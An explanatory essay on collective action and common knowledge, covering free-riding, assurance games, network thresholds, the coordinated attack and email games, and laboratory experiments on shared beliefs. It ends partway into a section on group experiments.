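# Collective Action and Beliefs About Whether Others Will Act

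## What people need to believe before they act together

Collective action is action that people take together towards a shared goal, such as a strike, a protest, a boycott or a treaty. It often fails to happen even when everyone involved wants the result. Sometimes each person would rather leave the work to the others, and sometimes each is willing to help but doubts that enough others will. These problems look the same from outside but need different remedies. People who would rather leave the work to others need a new reason to help, while those who doubt the others may need only grounds to expect that they will take part.

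### Free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free-riding, which is staying out of a joint effort because others will supply the benefit anyway. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) disputes the assumption that a group with a common interest will act on it. Olson's argument depends on the idea of a public good, which he defined as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. His dictionary article *Collective Action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farm organisation asks them for dues to lobby for the tariff. A farmer who pays nothing still sells at the higher price if the tariff passes, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it does. So he keeps his money, and if the others reason the same way, the organisation gets nothing.

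Olson held that this happens in large groups even when the members agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Size reduces each member's return on effort. In a group of ten identical members, each gets back a tenth of what his own effort produces, and in a group of a million, a millionth. Olson also rejected the objection that a sensible member will contribute for fear that his refusal will lead everyone else to refuse. In a large organisation, he wrote, the loss of one contributor makes no noticeable difference to anyone, so nobody reacts to it. His best evidence is that no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though governments can draw on patriotism and provide law and order. Large groups therefore need compulsion or "selective incentives", meaning rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. One example is a union making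 membership a condition of employment.

*Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom) reports that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that starkly, the argument is too strong. In *Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver cited empirical findings against Olson's rule about size and explained them by noting that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. People's motives are also more mixed than Olson's argument requires. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025) lists among them wanting other people's good opinion and disliking being a "sucker", someone whose efforts others free ride on.

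### Lack of assurance

A person who would contribute as long as she is not the only one has a different problem from Olson's farmer. Game theorists call her situation an assurance game. *Rational Ritual* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Chwe, credits the name to a 1967 article by Amartya Sen. Another name is the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone.

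Suppose Ann and Ben each choose whether to join or stay out. Whoever stays out gets 3 whatever the other does. Whoever joins gets 5 if the other joins too and 0 if not. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben joins | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann joins** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann stays out** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Ben joining. Joining is worth 5*p* to her on average and staying out is worth 3, so she joins only if *p* is at least 0.6. Both joining and both staying out are stable outcomes, meaning that neither person gains by changing only their own choice. Ann and Ben each prefer that both join, which is worth 5 to each of them, but the payoffs alone do not determine which outcome they reach. If each thinks the other has a 0.5 chance of joining, both stay out.

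This becomes a free-rider problem if staying out is worth 6 when the other person joins, because the person who stays out still gets the benefit and saves the effort. Staying out is then worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*, which exceeds 5*p* for every probability from 0 to 1. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Ann stays out even if she is certain Ben will join, so no news about him can change her decision. Chwe therefore argues that free-riding calls for a change in people's motives, through sanctions or repeated dealings, while an assurance problem can be solved without changing anyone's motives.

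Larger groups make the decision more sensitive to belief. Suppose ten people face the same payoffs and the action succeeds only if at least six of them join. A joiner gets 5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. For it to succeed, she needs at least five of the other nine to join. If each of them joins independently with probability *q*, her chance of success is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of C(9, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of nine.

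| Chance that each other person joins | Chance of success for a joiner | Average value of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 1.3 | Stay out (3) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | Stay out (3) |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 4.5 | Join |

The break-even point is about 0.54, so someone who thinks each colleague is 50% likely to join stays out, but a slightly higher estimate is enough for her to join. How steeply the chance of success rises with *q* depends on the assumption that colleagues decide independently. Real people hear the same rumours and tend to move together. In the extreme case where all nine make the same choice, the chance of success is *q* and the break-even point returns to 0.6.

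### When confidence in others discourages

Scholars often disagree about which of these games best describes a real failure to act together. Michael Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, observed that most writers on public goods had assumed a Prisoner's Dilemma, and questioned whether it describes people's preferences correctly. Runge's *Institutions and the Free Rider* (1984) proposed the assurance problem as an alternative, in which a person can do best by contributing voluntarily if institutions coordinate people's expectations of one another. Chwe adds that even punishing free-riders involves an assurance problem, since people usually want to help punish them only if others will too.

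Many cases combine a coordination problem with free-riding. David Hume's example of draining a shared meadow, which Cullity quotes from the *Treatise* of 1739–40, involves both. Two neighbours manage it because they easily know each other's mind, but a thousand people fail, partly because they struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and partly because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

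Expecting more people to take part can therefore make a person either more or less willing to join. Economists call the participants' choices strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second. Ann and Ben's choices are complements, and so are those of a protester who feels safer in a bigger crowd. Chwe's example of substitutes is someone who likes the beach only when it is not crowded. Cullity's is policing, where a person may be happy to let millions of others pay for a police force, yet join a vigilante group if there is no force at all.

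The same person can move from one condition to the other. If the ten-person example is changed so that success benefits all ten, whether or not they joined, and joining is a burden, one person's joining makes a difference only if exactly five of the other nine join. The probability of that is about 0.17 when each joins with probability 0.4, rises to 0.25 at 0.5, falls back to 0.17 at 0.7 and is below 0.01 at 0.9. Expecting more of the others to join therefore gives her more reason to join until this probability peaks, and less reason after that, because they are likely to succeed without her. An organiser who announces a huge expected turnout may encourage or discourage listeners, depending on which side of the peak their expectations fall.

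### Why willingness is not enough

In the two-person game, where choices are complements, Ann may want the joint action and be fairly sure that Ben wants it too, yet still stay out. Ben faces the same payoffs, so he will join only if he is confident enough that she will. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Ben is willing in principle, but only a 0.5 probability that, if willing, he trusts her enough to act. She then puts the probability that he joins at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the 0.6 she needs to join. So even if both are willing, Ann's doubt about whether Ben trusts her is enough to stop her.

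A first-order belief is about the matter itself, such as whether the action would do any good. Ann's belief that Ben wants the action is a second-order belief, because it is about what someone else believes or wants. Her belief about whether Ben thinks she wants it is a third-order belief. The sequence has no natural end, because Ben's confidence in Ann depends on what he thinks she believes about him. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) describes this problem in a hunt with three participants. A hunter tells her first companion that the second knows she is willing. She then has to tell the second that the first has heard this, and then go back and tell the first that she has done so. If the hunters are cautious enough, they will call off the hunt over a doubt at any of these levels.

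### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student has heard this privately, so it is mutual knowledge, but each may think that she alone knows. When one student then says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that the others know she knows.

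If *E*(*A*) means "everyone knows *A*", then mutual knowledge of *A* is *E*(*A*), and common knowledge of *A* is the endless series *E*(*A*), *E*(*E*(*A*)), *E*(*E*(*E*(*A*))) and so on, all true at once. No one can think through an endless series. The philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, avoided this problem by starting from a public basis, such as the remark in the classroom, that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that the remark took place; it gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe so; and it indicates the fact in question. If the people also know that they reason alike, every higher level follows, in the sense that each of them *could* work it out if she tried.

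The economist Robert Aumann gave a different test in 1976. For each person, he sorted all possible situations into sets whose members that person cannot tell apart. A step leads from one situation to another that somebody cannot distinguish from it, and each step can involve a different person. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that such steps can reach from the actual one. Ben may know that Ann is willing, and Ann may know that he knows. But her willingness is not common knowledge if a longer chain of "for all she knows, he might think" ends at a situation in which she is unwilling.

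Chwe applies the distinction to bread in Egypt. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of a loaf in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice that her own loaf had changed but could not tell how many others had noticed the same, whereas a price rise is immediately public. The case illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it, since a slightly smaller loaf is also easier to overlook.

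Whether real people ever share common knowledge in the strict sense is disputed. *Who's afraid of common knowledge? (2024)* accepts some of the arguments that they do not, and treats common knowledge as something only ideally rational people share. A weaker standard, common *p*-belief, requires only a probability of at least *p* at every level. Something like this may be enough for Ann, who needs a probability of 0.6, not certainty.

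### Thresholds and who knows them

People differ in their participation thresholds, the number or share of others they must expect to act before they act too. Chwe describes a protest in which militants come out with only a few companions, moderates join only if the crowd is large enough to make protesting seem reasonable, and hangers-on come for the crowd itself. When people with low thresholds act, they can lead people with higher thresholds to join in turn. This mechanism appears in accounts of the Leipzig protests of 1989. But people have to know about each other's thresholds, and in Chwe's model (1996) they learn of them through their social network.

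Lecture slides from the University of Illinois present his simplest case. Each of four people is ready to revolt if at least three people, including her, take part, and each knows only her friends' thresholds. If they are cautious, each revolts only when she is sure that enough others will.

In the first arrangement, the friendships form a square, so each person has two friends and does not know the person opposite. Each person knows of three people who are ready, including herself, and three are enough. Yet all four stay home. Person 1 knows that her friend, person 2, is ready, but she knows nothing about person 2's other friend, person 3. For all person 1 knows, person 3 would never revolt, in which case person 2 would know of only two ready people and stay home. So person 1 cannot count on person 2, and by the same reasoning none of the four can count on any other.

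If the same four friendships instead form a kite, with persons 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle and person 4 attached to one of them, the three in the triangle revolt. Each knows that all three are willing, and knows that the other two know it. Person 4, who is friends with only one of them, stays at home. The number of willing people and the number of friendships are the same as before. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe (2000) concludes that in models of this type a network helps people coordinate in exactly two ways, by letting later joiners know about earlier ones and by creating common knowledge among those who join at the same stage.

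In the square, everyone's beliefs about her friends are correct but incomplete. Groups can also be wrong about themselves. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area favoured it. An opponent of segregation who shared that belief would have expected very few others to join them.

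A pollster could correct such an error by telling each person the true figure in private. That would correct second-order beliefs but might leave third-order beliefs unchanged, since each person could still think her neighbours had not been told. In the ten-person example, a private correction is enough if it raises her estimate of the probability of the others joining above 0.54, but it doesn't help if she thinks they are all still waiting for one another. To understand any attempt at joint action, we therefore need to find out who had to believe what about whom, and whether changing that belief changed the action.

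## Two generals: why confirming messages are not enough

Exchanging messages and replies cannot make two parties certain that they will act together if any message might fail to arrive. Computer scientists working on unreliable networks found this in the 1970s. Their standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978.

### The coordinated attack problem

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe an army split into two divisions on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley. The divisions will win if they attack at the same moment, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have made no plan in advance, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

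In this case the messenger gets through every time. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and General B receives the proposal. But A does not know that B has it, so B sends the messenger back to confirm. A receives the confirmation, but B does not know that, and he realises that A will not attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and whoever sent the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

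A cleverer exchange of messages would not help the generals. Suppose some procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, and on some nights it leads both to attack.

1. Among those nights, pick one on which the fewest messages arrive. Say that General A sent the last message to arrive.
2. Imagine a night that goes the same way up to that message, except that it fails to arrive and so does every later one. A sees exactly what he saw before, so he attacks.
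3. Because the procedure guarantees a joint attack, B attacks as well.
4. This night also ends in an attack, with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice made in step 1.

The generals could avoid this result only by attacking on a night when no message arrives at all, which they can't do because they have no plan. So any procedure that prevents a general from ever attacking alone also prevents him from attacking at all. This holds even when every message arrives, because each general's choice depends on the possibilities he cannot rule out.

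According to Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals fail because a guaranteed joint attack has to be common knowledge between them when it happens, and messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge. Because the joint attack is guaranteed, if A attacks, he can infer that B is attacking, B can infer the same about A, and each can infer that the other has made the inference, without end. A delivered message adds only one level of knowledge.

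No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for the generals, but it is for some other tasks. Halpern and Moses compare the generals with Alice and Bob, two children who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Neither can the first time, but Alice then reasons that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean, so she says yes the second time, and so does Bob. If their father had told each of them privately, Alice could not have assumed that Bob had heard, so she would have learned nothing from his first answer. Two muddy children need two levels of knowledge, and *k* muddy children need *k*.

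Generals who accepted a small risk of attacking alone could coordinate easily. Suppose A sends three messengers, each with an independent 0.9 chance of arriving, and attacks at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Halpern and Moses note that such procedures exist if message losses follow suitable probabilities. The generals in the story would reject them because they insist on being sure.

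### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that the problem can remain even when people weigh probabilities instead of demanding certainty. The version below gives the safe action a fixed payoff, like the variant in Harvey Lederman's *Common Knowledge* (2017), but uses Ann and Ben's payoffs.

A fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. In good conditions, a person who joins gets 5 if the other joins too and 0 otherwise. In bad conditions, a person who joins always gets 0. A person who stays out gets 3 in either case. Only Ann sees how the coin fell. If conditions are good, Ann's computer automatically emails Ben's, his computer automatically replies, hers replies to the reply, and so on. Each message has the same small probability *e* of getting lost, independently of the others, so the exchange eventually stops. Ann and Ben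 then each see how many messages their own computer sent and choose whether to join.

Suppose Ann's last message went unanswered. Either it got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. So the probability that her own message got lost is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1 / (2 − *e*).

For *e* = 0.1, this probability is 0.526. It is always above one half, because Ben's reply can get lost only if her message has arrived. A more reliable network makes the exchange longer but barely changes the probability, which is still just over 0.5 when *e* is 0.001.

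The rest of the argument is an induction that starts with the fewest messages. If Ann's computer sent nothing, she knows conditions are bad and stays out. If Ben's sent nothing, either conditions are bad, which had probability 0.5 at the start, or they are good and Ann's first message got lost, which had probability 0.05. He therefore puts the probability of good conditions at 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and stays out. If Ann's computer sent one message, she puts the probability that Ben's sent nothing, and that he therefore stays out, at 0.526. The probability that he joins is then at most 0.474, and she needs it to be at least 0.6, so she stays out too.

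| Player | Messages sent | Highest probability that conditions are good and the other joins | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | Stay out |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | Stay out |
| Ann | 1 | 0.474 | Stay out |
| Ben | 1 | 0.474 | Stay out |
| Ann | 2 | 0.474 | Stay out |

Each row depends on the one above it, and the table continues this way indefinitely. After ten messages each, Ann and Ben both know that conditions are good, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet neither joins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses the same induction, with a gain of 2 from acting together and a loss of 4 from acting alone. If the good conditions were common knowledge, both joining would be a stable outcome.

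### What the result depends on

Many people find this hard to accept, and the proof does rely on some odd features of the game, such as the computers being able to go on replying for ever. Lederman reports that Rubinstein already recognised that the players can coordinate if the exchange has to stop after a number of messages fixed in advance.

Suppose that *e* = 0.1, conditions are good, and Ann's computer sends one message to which Ben's cannot reply. Ann thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Ben has received it, which is above the 0.6 she needs, so she joins. Ben joins if the message arrives, so both join with probability 0.9. If Ben's computer can send a single reply, Ann doubts that he got her message when she hears nothing back. She therefore joins only if the reply reaches her, and the probability that both join falls to 0.9², or 0.81. With a limit of ten messages, it falls to 0.35.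 Each extra confirmation makes joint action less likely because the players come to depend on it.

The size of the loss from acting alone matters too. If staying out were worth 2 instead of 3, Ann would need only a 0.4 probability that Ben will join. The 0.474 she has after one unanswered message would be enough, and both could join whenever her first message arrived, even with unlimited replies.

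The proof also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. In laboratory experiments, people rarely reason through that many steps.

The result may not depend on automatic email, though. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it survives more realistic timing of messages, and also survives with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. He thought it might survive even when players can decide whether to communicate.

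### Common *p*-belief

Common *p*-belief, a weaker standard that requires only a probability of at least *p* at every level, can hold even when the channel is unreliable. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed how to test for it without checking the levels one by one. The fact in question is common *p*-belief if an event has happened that, whenever it happens, leads everyone to give a probability of at least *p* to the event itself and at least *p* to the fact. Lederman warns that when *p* is below 1, this test and a level-by-level check can give different answers.

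Suppose an organiser makes an announcement only when joint action is worthwhile, and Ann and Ben each hear it with an independent probability of 0.95. When both hear it, each is sure that the action is worthwhile and 95% sure that the other heard, so it is common 0.95-belief that the action is worthwhile. If each plans to join on hearing the announcement, a person who hears it expects 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 from joining and 3 from staying out. After an announcement, both join with probability 0.9025, and only one joins with probability 0.095.

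Ann does not have common knowledge here, because she allows a 5 per cent chance that Ben missed the announcement. Email that loses 5 per cent of its messages is just as reliable, yet with email nobody joins. The difference is that someone who hears the announcement does not have to worry about falling short of a required number of messages. Suppose Ann and Ben tried to treat some number of emails, say six, as their signal to join. Whoever sent the sixth and got no reply would think it more likely than not that it had got lost, and would stay out. Seven emails would then be needed, and the same would be true of the seventh.

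*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way, whereas Rubinstein informed only one. The risky action then becomes possible if messages fail rarely enough. The highest tolerable failure rate depends on the payoffs, and for Ann and Ben it is 0.4. Common *p*-belief makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. Ann and Ben could both ignore the announcement, because staying out is still the best reply to someone who stays out.

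### Larger groups

When there is no announcement, what people know about each other depends on who talks to whom. In Chwe's example of four people ready to revolt, three acted when they formed a triangle of friends, but no one acted when the four formed a square. A triangle is a clique, a group in which everyone talks to everyone else, so its members have common knowledge of one another's willingness to act.

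*Common Knowledge on Networks* turns this into a rule for larger networks, in which a person joins if she belongs to a clique of some size *k* whose members are all willing to act in a group of *k*. In its six-person example, A has three friends, B, C and D, who do not talk to each other. All four would act in a group of three, so A knows of more willing people than she needs. But she also knows that her friends don't know this about one another, so she stays at home. B forms a triangle with E and F, and those three join. If A assumed that everyone knew what she knew, she would go out and might find herself nearly alone. In simulated networks of 100 people, the clique rule led some people to take part often and others hardly ever. Participation was much more even when people copied their neighbours.

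In Chwe's model, a large group can act without forming one large clique, because people can join in stages. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, gives the example of ten people whose thresholds, counting themselves, are 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10. The two people with a threshold of 2 assure each other that they will act, then tell the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have joined. Older bandwagon models predict that nobody in this group will act, because nobody will start alone. This fits the conclusion in Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* that such models overstate how fragile collective action is.

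Collective action can still be fragile. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 10 instead, no group smaller than all ten could start, because every smaller group would contain someone who needs more people than the group has. All ten would then have to agree together.

A person's place in the network can also make her more cautious than her own threshold would. De Jaegher considers three people, the first of whom needs one companion while the others each need two. The first has to hear that both others are available, because the second will act only after hearing from the third. She therefore behaves as if she needed two companions herself. De Jaegher's general remedy is a committee whose size equals the highest threshold in the population. Its members all talk to one another, and everyone else hears from the committee. Anyone can sit on it, so an organiser needs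 to know only the highest threshold.

People in Chwe's model act on what they know for certain, whereas *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies very large networks in which people act on probabilities. Each person can take a risky action that benefits her only if conditions are good and all her immediate neighbours take it too. She receives one private signal about the conditions, then learns the signals of everyone within *r* steps of her in the network. Even if each signal has only a 55% chance of being right, a large enough *r* makes everyone almost certain whether conditions are good.

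That is still not enough for her to act. She also needs what Rospuskova and colleagues call network *q*-belief. She must believe, with probability at least *q*, that conditions are good and that all her neighbours also have network *q*-belief, which in turn involves their neighbours. This is weaker than common *q*-belief, which involves beliefs about the whole population at every level. The payoffs determine *q*, which is 0.6 for payoffs like Ann and Ben's.

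If people stand in a line, nobody acts when *q* is higher than the accuracy of a single signal, however large *r* is. With *r* = 10, each person sees 21 signals and shares all but one of them with the neighbour on either side. Someone far along the line who has seen mostly bad signals stays out. Her neighbour has seen all her signals except the outermost, and he thinks there is a probability of at least 0.45 that this one is bad and so keeps her out. He therefore cannot be 60 per cent sure that she will act, so he stays out too. The same reasoning applies to each neighbour in turn, until even people who have seen only good signals stay out. Distance along the line plays the same role as the number of messages in Rubinstein's game.

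This chain breaks on a two-dimensional grid. Neighbours each see 2*r* + 1 signals that the other does not, which is 21 when *r* is 10 and 201 when *r* is 100. People cannot confidently predict any single unseen signal, but they can predict the share of good ones among hundreds fairly well. So for any *q* below 1, if *r* is large enough, there is a stable outcome in which people very probably act when conditions are good. Rospuskova and colleagues assume that people pass on their signals truthfully, and they have not yet classified every network between the line and the grid.

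### Do people need common knowledge, and can they have it?

Philosophers disagree about what results like these imply for ordinary life. Lederman separates common knowledge in the technical sense from "public information", by which he means the openness of something that happens in front of everyone. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jane Heal, two people are dining together when a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. The quarrel is public between them. Discussions of the topic usually start from the claim that public information is common knowledge, though Lederman adds that few people accept this as it stands.

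Lederman thinks the email game does not show that people who coordinate must have every level of knowledge, even though Ann and Ben stay at home at every finite level. One of his reasons is that everyday communication always has a limit. He also points out that if it seems reasonable for Ann to join after a great many messages, the fault may lie in the assumptions that rule this out, including the assumption of common certainty that both players are rational. If Ann and Ben have only common *p*-belief in each other's rationality and in the rules of the game, then for suitable values of *p* they can join after finitely many messages.

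*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues, 1999) explains why common knowledge looks impossible to attain, because everyone seemingly has to learn infinitely many new facts. Lederman is unconvinced by the appeal to infinity, since he already holds infinitely many beliefs without strain. For every number *n* above zero, he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times.

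Halpern and Moses had a better objection, based on timing. Suppose every message arrives, either instantly or after exactly one second, with no record of when it was sent. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know which delay occurred, so he must allow for her wait, and she must allow for his. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. A shared clock and a time written on the message would solve the problem, but real clocks are imprecise, and children listening to their father do not all understand his sentence at the same instant. Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, people cannot gain common knowledge of any new fact. This did not alarm them, because only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. For actions that may happen a moment apart, a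 weaker, attainable state of knowledge is enough.

In 2018 Lederman added an objection that does not involve messages or clocks. Two people look at a sailing boat whose mast is three metres tall. It is surely public between them that the mast is taller than one metre. But if it looks three metres tall to one of them, then for all she knows it looks slightly shorter to the other. If it did, then for all he knew it would look slightly shorter still to her. Enough of these steps lead to a height below one metre, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Similar arguments apply to common belief and its probabilistic versions, so moving to common *p*-belief does not automatically avoid the problem. Immerman replied in 2021 that people sometimes know that something could not look different to someone else, which would stop the chain at its first step.

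Ann and Ben don't need this dispute to be settled. Each needs only a probability of 0.6 that the other will join, and Lederman's chain of reasoning probably applies less well to an announcement, which a person either hears or misses, than to a height, which can shrink slightly at every step. Lederman himself has conjectured that a few levels of mutual knowledge are enough to explain how public information affects ordinary people.

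## Laboratory tests of common knowledge, with people and with language models

In Rubinstein's email game, Ann and Ben are perfect reasoners, and they stay at home however many messages get through. To test what ordinary people do, researchers offer them a game in which acting together pays best and acting alone pays worst, then vary what the players know about each other's knowledge. Under the strict theory, nobody should risk acting until the key fact is common knowledge. If a few levels of knowing what the other knows are enough, as Lederman conjectures, people should start taking the risk before that point.

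### Messengers and loudspeakers

In 2014 Kyle Thomas, a doctoral student in psychology at Harvard, and his coauthors Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published a laboratory test of common knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

Participants played either a butcher or a baker. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the baker can make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depends on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher makes hot dogs only if their price is high enough. The researchers varied how news of a good price reached the two players. The results Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) are rounded and differ slightly from the Association's.

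| How the news travels | What the baker knows about the butcher | Chose joint work (Harvard Gazette) | Chose joint work (Association for Psychological Science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A messenger tells the baker | Nothing | about 15% | about 10% |
| The messenger tells both | He knows the price, but not that the baker knows it | about 50% | just under half |
| The messenger tells both, and tells the butcher that the baker will hear | He knows the price and that the baker knows it, but not that the baker knows this about him | about 50% | just under half |
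| A loudspeaker tells everyone | Everything is public | about 85% | about 90% |

The theory predicts the large difference between the first row and the last, but the middle rows are harder to explain. In the second row, the butcher has heard the price but doesn't know whether the baker has. The baker is in that same position in the first row, where only about 15% of people take the risk. A baker who thought this through would expect the butcher not to make hot dogs, and so would make rolls, yet about half of the bakers made buns.

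In the third row, the butcher is in the position the baker was in in the second, so there is about an even chance that he will make hot dogs. The baker's prospects are much better, but bakers were no more willing to cooperate than before. They seem to have distinguished only between news that they alone had, news that the other person also had, and public news. Bigger rewards didn't make much difference either. Thomas said that only about 15% cooperated under private knowledge, even when his team varied the payouts or the number of people.

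### Working out the level for oneself

Thomas's team told participants exactly who knew what, but outside a laboratory people usually have to work that out for themselves. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025) had 802 people play the Canteen Dilemma, a game in which players must work out who knows what.

Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time. They would like to meet for coffee in the canteen, but they have time only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. The worst outcomes are going to different places or going to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

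Someone who arrives at 9:00 must go to her office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that her colleague came at either 8:40 or 9:00, and that if he came at 9:00 he will be in his office. If that risk is enough to send her to her own office, then someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry that her colleague came at 8:50 and reasoned the same way. The same reasoning applies to 8:30, 8:20 and every earlier time. Someone who arrives at 8:30 knows that both arrived before 9:00 and that her colleague knows it too. Each ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge. A pair can be sure of never separating only if both go to their offices every day.

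The main experiment had 680 online participants, who each started with $10 and could play up to ten rounds. Players in a pair lost as little as 1 cent each if they met in the canteen and 2 cents each if they both went to their offices. Going to different places could cost $9.21 in a single round. Penalties also depended on how sure each player claimed to be that the other would make the same choice. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each. The average participant kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs still had money after ten rounds.

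When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time, but when one arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs chose different places. Experience didn't help much. Across all rounds, players chose the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. Online players became a little more cautious after a failure, but their later failures just happened at earlier arrival times.

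Going to the canteen was a reasonable choice for players who arrived early. Nearly everyone who arrived at 8:40 or before went there, so a player who arrived at 8:30 and chose her office would usually have ended up apart from her colleague. A player who arrived at 8:50 had no good choice, because her colleague was about equally likely to be in either place. The pair could have avoided these losses only if both gave up the canteen, and the rules did not let them agree to do so.

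The players did misjudge how safe they were. Bolander and colleagues asked them to imagine agreeing with their colleague in advance on a time at which going to the canteen would be safe. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. Doubts about the colleague's intelligence cannot explain this, because the two could agree beforehand. Asked another question, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both were in time. That figure is weaker evidence, since many people use "common knowledge" to mean something that everybody knows.

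Bolander and colleagues also wondered whether people just liked the idea of coffee, or doubted that their online partners had seen the same rules. To check, they read the rules aloud to a class of 12 students and replaced the arrival times with numbered cards and the two rooms with white and black stones. The results looked much the same. In interviews afterwards, most of the students still believed that some cards were low enough to make the riskier stone completely safe.

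People can therefore respond strongly to common knowledge when somebody points it out, and still fail to notice when they lack it.

### Believing that one is trusted

A person may also hold back because she doubts that her partner trusts her. Jansson and Eriksson (2015) tested this in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*. Each player earned 150 Swedish kronor if both cooperated, 100 for playing safe and nothing for cooperating alone, so cooperating was worthwhile only if the partner was at least two-thirds likely to cooperate too.

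In the first experiment, 234 students at Stockholm University answered four questions about how much people in general can be trusted. Jansson and Eriksson labelled roughly half of them "high trusters" and the rest "low trusters". The students then played a series of games, each with a new anonymous partner. In each game, they learned something different about the labels.

Students who knew their partner's label cooperated with 58% of high trusters and 31% of low trusters, a difference of 28 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. This is an effect of second-order belief, because the label describes what the partner thinks of other people. Simple favouritism towards similar people cannot explain it, since low trusters also preferred to cooperate with high trusters.

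Jansson and Eriksson then looked at third-order belief, here a person's belief about whether her partner thinks she trusts him. When both players knew a student's label, high trusters cooperated 52% of the time and low trusters 31%, a difference of 21 points. Some of that difference could exist because high trusters are more trusting. But in one group of students, the difference was only 11 points (50% against 39%) when nobody knew any labels. It grew to 27 points (61% against 34%) when the partner knew the student's label, although the student still knew nothing about the partner. Apparently the high trusters expected their partners to count on them, and the low trusters expected them not to.

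The second experiment addressed the remaining doubt by assigning the labels at random and telling players so. Each person played half of the games under each label. Choices still depended strongly on the partner's label and on what the partner had heard about the player's label. A label can therefore affect cooperation even when everyone knows it is meaningless, presumably because each player expects the other to respond to it.

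Better beliefs did not make cooperation a good bet, though. In the first experiment, the only group that cooperated more than two-thirds of the time, at 68%, was high trusters who knew that their partner was a high truster but had not been told their own label. When both players knew both labels, the rate was 61%.

### Groups with a threshold

When a group has more than two people, each person has to estimate how many others will join. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, reports three online experiments on this problem. The first two had 4,111 participants in total, and the third had 1,469.

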